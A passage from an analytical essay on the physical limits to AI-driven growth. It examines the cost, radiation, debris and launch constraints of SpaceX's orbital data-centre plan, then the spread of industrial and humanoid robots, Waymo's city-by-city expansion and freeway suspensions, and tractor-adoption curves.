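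If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would also have to replace 200,000 a year to keep a million in orbit. That alone would take about 4,300 launches a year.

Launch rates can grow quickly. SpaceX flew its Falcon rockets about 26 times in 2020 and about 165 times in 2025, doubling the rate roughly every two years. At that pace, going from 145 launches a year to 14,300 would take between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years, and Starship has not yet reached 145 launches a year. More launches would also need more launch sites and new permits. Capable AI might speed up the factories and the paperwork, but each launch would still make a lot of noise and close some airspace and sea.

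Fuel would be a smaller obstacle. A Starship launch burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which holds about as much energy as 100 tonnes of AI1 satellites would generate in 12 weeks. That is eight times the energy payback time of Binder's complete ground-based solar power system. Launching from Earth would therefore be a poor way to double an energy supply every few weeks, but a 12-week payback hardly matters to a company that wants to run computers for five years.

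Chips may run short before rockets do, and moving computers into orbit does not relieve a chip shortage. SpaceX lists chips among the project's limiting factors and is planning a chip factory with the carmaker Tesla. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX warned in its prospectus that it could not secure enough chips.

### Radiation and repair

Radiation harms chips in orbit in two ways. Trapped charge builds up slowly, as it did in the cameras at Fukushima. A single fast particle can also free enough charge in a memory cell to change a 0 to a 1, or occasionally cause a short circuit that destroys the chip. Earth's magnetic field deflects many of these particles, but it protects less near the poles, which dawn-dusk orbits cross about 14 times a day.

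Google's Suncatcher study tested one of the company's AI chips in a proton beam. A shielded chip is expected to receive about 750 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation, over five years in orbit. The chip's memory was the most sensitive part and began to behave irregularly at about 2,000 rads, nearly three times that dose. No chip failed permanently from accumulated dose at up to 15,000 rads. Low orbit is mild compared with Fukushima's Unit 2, where a robot would have received the five-year dose in about five minutes at 100 sieverts an hour.

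Errors from single particles are harder to judge. Extra check bits let a computer find and correct most of these errors in its memory, and a rare mistake in one user's answer does little harm. Errors can do more harm in training, where thousands of chips share their results and an error in one can spread to the rest. The Suncatcher study considered the error rate probably acceptable for answering users but left the effect on training to further work. Starmind's satellites would mostly answer users, which is better suited to orbit than training is.

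Ordinary failures may matter more than radiation. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. If each fault had disabled a chip for good, about 8% of the chips would have failed in a year. At that rate, a satellite that nobody could repair would have only two-thirds of its chips left after five years. The true loss is lower because many faults clear after a restart. On the ground, a technician could replace a failed chip within days.

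Chips also go out of date. The owner of a data centre on Earth can install new chips and keep the building, power supply and cooling. SpaceX says its design accepts computing modules from any supplier, which makes it easier to change the chips in the next satellite but not in one already in orbit. Replacing the chips in an orbiting satellite would mean discarding a working solar array and radiator, unless a robot could swap the modules in space, and no such service exists for satellites like these.

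### Debris and the night sky

Amazon and the satellite operator Viasat, which both compete with SpaceX, asked the FCC to refuse the licence, citing the risk of collisions and the crowding of useful orbits. SpaceX replied that Starmind would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. It gets this figure by drawing a tube one kilometre wide around each orbit, and the arithmetic is right.

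Empty volume is a poor measure of safety, however, because satellites in crossing orbits sweep through so much of it. The lowest group in SpaceX's sample layout has 249,750 satellites in a band 32 kilometres deep, or about one for every 80,000 cubic kilometres. Suppose one of them dies and crosses the paths of the others at a relative speed of seven kilometres a second. Two satellites this large would touch if their centres passed within an area of roughly 1,000 square metres. In a year the dead one would sweep through

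7 km/s × 0.001 km² × 31.6 million s = about 220,000 km³

and would hit another satellite two or three times if none of them moved aside. The network can be safe only if its working satellites keep dodging the dead ones.

SpaceX has a good record of managing its satellites. It told the FCC that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites was inactive in orbit, and that it moves satellites to avoid even a very small risk of collision. At the same failure rate, a million satellites would include about 100 dead ones, and the others would have to avoid a few hundred collisions a year. Most Starlink satellites also fly lower, where drag from the thin air brings a dead satellite down sooner. SpaceX plans to check new satellites at low altitude before raising them, which should catch early faults but not those that appear after three years.

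In one group of dawn-dusk satellites, 11,131 would share a single ring, spaced about four kilometres apart. They would move in the same direction at nearly the same speed, so a collision between two of them would be much gentler than one with an object crossing the ring. Such an object would have about half a second to pass between one satellite and the next.

Disposing of old satellites is a separate problem, because replacing 200,000 a year would mean burning up about 430,000 tonnes of metal and silicon in the upper atmosphere, more than 20 times the mass of meteoric dust that arrives naturally. SpaceX has asked for permission to dispose of some satellites without bringing them back through the atmosphere, and CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the FCC put off that decision. SpaceX accepts that scientists do not yet fully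 understand the effects of re-entry, and proposes to measure those effects while starting with far fewer satellites. It also argued that American environmental law does not cover operations in space, and the FCC carried out no environmental review.

*FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the licence. SpaceX aims to make the satellites barely visible even in the darkest skies. That would help people looking up more than it would help large telescopes, which can detect objects millions of times fainter.

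### The cost of a kilowatt

At 70 kilowatts per tonne, each kilowatt of computing needs about 14 kilograms of satellite, so the extra cost of putting computers in orbit is at least the price of launching that mass. Space Insider estimates that launching 1,000 AI chips and their equipment, which together weigh a little over 16 tonnes, would cost about $74,000 per chip on a Falcon 9 and $1,600 per chip at SpaceX's long-term target for Starship. These figures imply launch prices of about $4,600 and $100 per kilogram.

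| Launch price per kilogram | Launch cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| $4,600 (Falcon 9) | $66,000 |
| $200 | $2,900 |
| $100 (Starship's long-term target) | $1,400 |

SpaceX built its first two Colossus II computing clusters on the ground for $2,700 per kilowatt, about a quarter of the usual cost, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That figure is too low to include the chips, so a satellite's structure, solar panels, radiator and launch would together have to cost roughly the same to match SpaceX's best result on Earth. At about $190 per kilogram, launch alone would cost that much. The Suncatcher study arrives at a similar threshold of $200 per kilogram, which Google thinks launch prices could reach by the mid-2030s.

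Free sunlight in orbit would save little, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. At six cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt of computers on the ground for five years costs about $2,600 in electricity. The chips cost more than $20,000 per kilowatt, wherever they run. Moving to orbit could therefore cut the total cost by about a tenth at best, and losing a tenth of the chips to faults would cancel that saving.

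SpaceX told the FCC that orbital data centres are the most cost-effective way to build computing infrastructure, but in its prospectus it warned investors that the technology was unproven and might never be commercially viable. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the sales pitch also calls for some skepticism, since SpaceX presented AI1 three days before it set the price of its shares.

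Critics have interests as well. Canales reports that the four independent cost models he reviewed put the cost of computing in orbit at one and a half to more than three times the cost on the ground. He used to work for Viasat, whose petition the FCC denied, but his launch figures come from SpaceX's filing and public approvals, so others can check them. Sam Altman, who has called orbital data centres "ridiculous", runs OpenAI, which competes with SpaceX's AI business.

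The better argument for orbit is speed. A company facing a wait of years for a grid connection might pay twice as much to run its chips now. This works only if rockets become available faster than power on Earth, and so far SpaceX itself is building much more on the ground. EconoTimes reports Musk's estimate that the company could add about 10 gigawatts of AI capacity on Earth in 2027, ten times what all the approved Starship launches could lift in a year.

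## How fast robots have spread so far

Industrial robots have been on the market since 1961, so there are long records of how fast they spread when people build, install and pay for them. About five million were working in factories in 2025, 9% more than in 2024, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. The IFR also reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, up 11%.

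At 9% a year, the stock doubles about every eight years. It more than doubled in the seven years to 2025, which implies average growth of at least 10.4% a year, so growth has slowed a little. The IFR forecasts that annual installations will grow by about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029.

For most countries, the IFR estimates the number of working robots by adding up past installations and assuming that each robot lasts 12 years. Evertiq (2025) puts the 2024 stock at 4,664,000, so growth of 9% in 2025 added about 420,000 robots. The other 180,000 or so installed that year offset robots that the IFR assumes had left service. If factories now keep their robots longer than 12 years, the true stock is larger than the estimate.

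### Growth in China and stagnation elsewhere

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

China installed 59% of the world's new robots in 2025, up from 54% (295,000 robots) in 2024. Subtracting China from the world totals leaves just under 250,000 robots in both years for the rest of the world as a whole. Installations in the European Union fell by 11% (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

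South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, Germany has 469, and the world average is 152, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). If the number of factory workers stayed the same and the number of robots kept growing by 9% a year, the world average would reach South Korea's present level in about 23 years.

Robots are also concentrated in a few industries. According to figures in Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), electronics, car making, and metal and machinery took 72% of China's new robots. In the United States, the car industry took 13,500 of about 38,000 new robots, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). These industries make the same products in huge numbers, which justifies the cost of arranging a production line around a robot. A builder who works on a different site every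 month has much less reason to buy one.

### What the counts leave out

The five million are all industrial robots, which the IFR defines as reprogrammable machines that can handle objects or tools along at least three axes. This definition excludes computer-controlled machine tools and single-purpose machines, although they do much of the automated work in a modern factory. It also excludes self-driving cars and the wheeled robots that carry shelves around warehouses. Amazon alone has more than a million robots in its warehouses.

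The IFR counts many such machines separately, as professional service robots. Makers shipped almost 250,000 of these in 2025, up 24%, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics, according to IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026). This growth in sales does not show how fast the number of robots in use is growing, because sales include robots that replace broken ones.

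A count also treats a robot that lifts car bodies all day the same as one that places phone parts for one shift a week. Measuring how much work robots do would require their operating hours and output, which few owners publish.

### Humanoid robots

Sales of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a very low base. The counts for the first half of 2026 vary widely.

| Source of the count | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 |
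|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | over 30,000 by Chinese makers alone |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | over 40,000 by China alone |

The first, second and fourth figures come from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), the third from Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) and the last from 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since some robots sold as humanoids have wheels instead of legs and others are child-sized. The research firms have less reason than the Chinese industry groups to favour a high number, so 19,000 to 25,000 seems the safer range.

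IDC found that humanoid robot shipments were 5.3 times those of a year earlier, while Counterpoint found that they had nearly quadrupled. At either rate, shipments doubled about every five or six months. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the robots, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). At this scale, the supply of magnets and other parts is not yet a serious limit.

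Most of these robots do little ordinary work. Over 60% went to entertainment, research, education and training-data collection, according to Counterpoint figures reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%* (杨, 2026). About 19% guided visitors or served customers in shops, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics.

The manufacturing share comes to about 2,900 robots in six months, while factories installed industrial robots at an average rate of roughly 300,000 every six months in 2025. Some of the humanoids do regular production work, including groups from AgiBot, the largest maker, on lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Others work on trial lines, and their sales show that buyers are interested but not that the robots earn back their price. Buyers of robots that collect training data are investing in the development of better robots, and this part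 of the demand will disappear if those better robots never arrive.

### Targets and deliveries

News reports often mix shipments with plans. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000. The first-half counts make this plausible, but it is still a forecast. The Chinese maker UBTech raised its 2026 target for one series of factory humanoids to 5,000. It shipped only about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, so it would have to make most of the 5,000 in the second half.

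Tesla has missed its targets for robots by much more. In March 2025 Elon Musk, who also runs Tesla, told its staff that the company aimed to build 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. The research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla shipped about 150, or 3% of the target. In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. In 2019 he predicted that more than a million self-driving Tesla taxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla's taxis began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a handful of cars and an employee in each.

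Tesla did better with ordinary cars. In 2016 it moved its goal of making 500,000 cars a year forward from 2020 to 2018. It made about 255,000 in 2018 and 510,000 in 2020, so it missed the new date but met the old one. It could also meet its robot targets late. However, carmakers already knew how to mass-produce cars, whereas nobody has yet shown that a humanoid can do a wide range of jobs well enough to justify its cost.

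### Waymo's growth

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, offers the best record of a single robotic system entering one new place after another. Its robotaxis carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

| Date | Cities open to the public | Vehicles | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 3 | about 700 | 150,000 |
| May 2025 | 4 | 1,500 | 250,000 |
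| February 2026 | 6, rising to 10 | about 3,000 | 400,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 15 | about 4,000 | over 500,000 |

The February figures for rides and cities come from *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) and *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (Engadget, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives the latest fleet size, and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) gives the latest number of rides. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from announcements and press reports at the time.

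Waymo's weekly rides doubled about every 11 months between October 2024 and February 2026. In the nine months since, they have grown by roughly a quarter, even though Waymo more than doubled its number of cities. At that pace, doubling would take more than two years. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) suggests a much higher total of about four million rides a month. But that estimate starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, and Waymo's rides across California reached only 1.53 million in September, its record month there.

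Each car also gives fewer rides now. The table implies more than 200 rides per car a week in 2024 and about 125 now. Data from California's regulator are consistent with this decline. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 47.9% of its distance in the state without a passenger between July and September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard thinks the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars may have been preparing new areas for service. In either case, a shortage of cars probably did not limit rides in California that summer.

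Waymo nevertheless plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report that Stumpf cites. The first target would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, and the second would mean doubling it every six months.

### What a new city requires

Waymo prepares for a new city in a fairly regular order. People first drive the cars around to map the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights in detail. The cars then drive themselves for months with a specialist behind the wheel. Next, employees ride without a specialist. Waymo was about to begin this stage in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa in July 2026, according to its *From the road* (2026). The service then opens to invited members of the public, and finally to anyone with the app. In Houston, invited riders started in February 2026, and Waymo opened the service to everyone later that year.

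The company also needs depots where it can charge, clean and repair the cars, and it has to teach local police and firefighters how to deal with them. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) describes months of such work. Weather can require more testing. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) says the company tested its cars through winters in Michigan, upstate New York and the Sierra Nevada before going to Denver. The Denver service opened in September, so its first winter with paying passengers is only beginning.

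A permit decision can delay or allow expansion into many places at once. In August 2026, a California regulator approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento, San Diego and more of the areas around San Francisco and Los Angeles. The area Waymo covers in its reports to the regulator grew from five counties to 18. Waymo opened in San Diego about two weeks after the approval.

People still help the cars remotely. Hubbard counts 161,824 times between July and September when a car in California stopped and the remote team assisted it, or 4.9 per thousand miles. There were about 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car needed help slightly less than once a day on average. If each stop took five minutes of someone's time, one person working an eight-hour shift could look after more than 100 cars. That is far less labor than one driver per car, but the rate of stops did not fall from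 one quarter to the next, so the amount of help grows with the distance driven.

### Whether later cities open faster

Waymo has become much faster at starting service in new cities. The table shows the time from when Waymo announced its plans (or, in Phoenix, first carried selected riders) until the public could ride without a specialist in the car.

| City | Start | First public driverless rides | Time taken |
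|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | April 2017 | October 2020 | 3.5 years |
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | March 2024 | 17 months |
| Denver | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 months |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | just over 9 months |

Waymo also prepares more cities at the same time. It opened four at once in February 2026 and three on one day in September. If it can keep doing this, a fixed wait of nine months per city need not slow its growth, because it could prepare 50 cities at once.

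But Tampa makes Waymo's expansion look faster than it has been. Waymo announced its plans for New Orleans and Minneapolis on the same day as Tampa, and it had not opened in either city a year later. In February, Waymo said its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026. By the end of October it had opened in nine, though that target may have included cities where it would only begin testing.

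Service in a new city also starts small. Herger lists only dozens of cars each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, with service areas of 50 to 60 square miles (130 to 155 square kilometres). San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, the three oldest markets, have about two-thirds of the fleet. Coverage within a city can grow quickly. In October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The expansion increased its total service area by about 16% but added no cars.

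### The freeway bans of 2026

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into construction zones on a California freeway, and the company stopped all freeway rides nationwide. It recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026). Waymo changed its software and began to restore freeway rides in late July. Its California rides in July and August were about 9% below June's, then rose by 24% in September.

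The repair did not work. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, including those that still allowed them. The California ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

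Nobody was hurt in the construction zones, and Waymo's overall safety record is good. The company says that over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. But a low average crash rate can hide repeated failures in one unusual situation. A construction crew can change a familiar road overnight, so a self-driving car may encounter a new environment in a city where it has driven for years.

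The episode also shows a drawback of copying software. Lessons from one Waymo car improve the whole fleet, but the cars also share the same faults, so problems with a few cars near San Francisco could end freeway rides in Phoenix and Miami.

Expansion is also expensive. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion between July and September 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Hong does not give Waymo's share of the loss. Investors and lenders have so far financed the expansion, with $16 billion in new funding in February and a $5 billion loan in October.

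### Tractors and the S-shaped curve

Slow spread was normal for earlier machines. The US farm census found tractors on about 4% of farms in 1920, 23% in 1940 and 47% in 1950. Figures like these usually follow an S-shaped curve, in which adoption is slow at first, speeds up and then levels off as it runs out of new users. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

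F is the share of users who have the technology at time t, K is the share at which it levels off, and m is the time when F reaches half of K. At the start, adoption grows exponentially at rate g. Later its growth rate is g × (1 − F/K), which falls to half of g at time m and to zero as F approaches K. Going from 10% to 90% of K takes 4.4/g years.

If we assume that every farm would eventually have had a tractor, the shares for 1920 and 1950 give a growth rate g of about 0.10 a year. The curve then predicts 24% for 1940, very close to the real figure, and a rise from 10% to 90% in 43 years. If g were 0.69 a year, which means doubling annually at first, the same rise would take a little over six years.

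The curve is much less useful for predicting where robots will level off. If five million robots were a tenth of the eventual total, their growth rate would be 10% below its early value, compared with 0.1% below if they were a thousandth. Ordinary swings in the car and electronics industries are larger than the difference between these cases. The ceiling can also move, because a robot that can do more kinds of work has more possible users.

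In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The lag was over a century for steamships but under 20 years for personal computers and the internet. Newer technologies have tended to arrive sooner, which is one reason not to apply the 45-year average to robots.

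### Lasting frictions or inadequate robots

Robots may have spread slowly because frictions such as permits, training, finance and caution slow down any new machine, however good it is. Or most robots may not have been good enough, so buyers were right to wait. If frictions are the main cause, better AI would speed up the spread only modestly. If the main cause is that robots weren't good enough, growth could jump once AI made them capable of most physical work. The calculation that a fully automated economy could double in about a year assumes that machines can already do this work and that only modest construction and delivery delays remain.

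An S-shaped adoption curve can result from friction, as people hear about a machine from neighbours and copy them. It can also result from differences between users. A large farm might profit from a poor tractor and a small farm only from a good one, so more farms would buy as tractors improved, even if every farmer decided instantly and correctly.

The second explanation fits the spread of tractors surprisingly well. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, modelled American farmers who faced no frictions and bought tractors as soon as doing so was profitable. Their model still reproduced the slow spread. Early tractors were heavy and could not work between rows of growing maize or cotton, which the Farmall made practical from 1924. Farm wages then fell in the 1930s, which kept horses and hired hands competitive, and rose in the 1940s. The model shows that decades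 of slow adoption can happen without frictions, though it does not prove that there were none.

Differences in robot density between countries may reflect wages and industries rather than frictions. Factories almost everywhere can buy the same models, yet South Korea has seven times the world's average density of robots. It also has high wages and specialises in cars and electronics, which suit existing robots best. A garment factory in a low-wage country may have no robots because they sew badly and cost more than its workers.

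Humanoids fit the second explanation better. Researchers and entertainers are buying more of them, so buyers can obtain and afford them, yet few go to factories. Waymo's record is mixed. Its cars failed in construction zones because they drove inadequately, but the California approval opened a large area to them without any change to the cars.

Limited ability and frictions also affect each other. Regulators would probably approve a robot with an excellent safety record sooner, and a robot that could learn a job in an afternoon would need much less of the engineering work that makes installation slow. The evidence suggests that limited ability has held back factory robots and humanoids more than frictions have. But Waymo's expansion suggests that substantial frictions remain even after a machine works well, because the company has a capable system and billions of dollars and still needs nine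 months or more to start service in a new city.

Better data could separate the effects of frictions from those of poor returns. Payback times would be the most useful, if researchers could match them with sales. Suppose a robot would repay its full cost within a year at 10,000 factories. Frictions would be weak if 8,000 of those factories had bought it after three years, but strong if only 800 had. Researchers cannot tell this from sales alone, because they do not know how many of the factories that did not buy would have profited.

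Repeat orders would help to interpret the humanoid trials. A factory that tests ten robots and then orders 500 has found them useful. If a factory sends them back, it could say whether they were too slow, broke down or raised safety concerns. Makers would also need to publish how many hours the robots worked and how often people had to step in.

For Waymo, the most informative record would be a calendar for each city showing which days were spent improving the driving and which were spent waiting for permits, depots or cars. A major software upgrade would then test which of these was delaying openings. If cities already in preparation opened much sooner after the upgrade, driving ability had been the constraint. If they opened no sooner, the delay came from permits, depots or the supply of cars.
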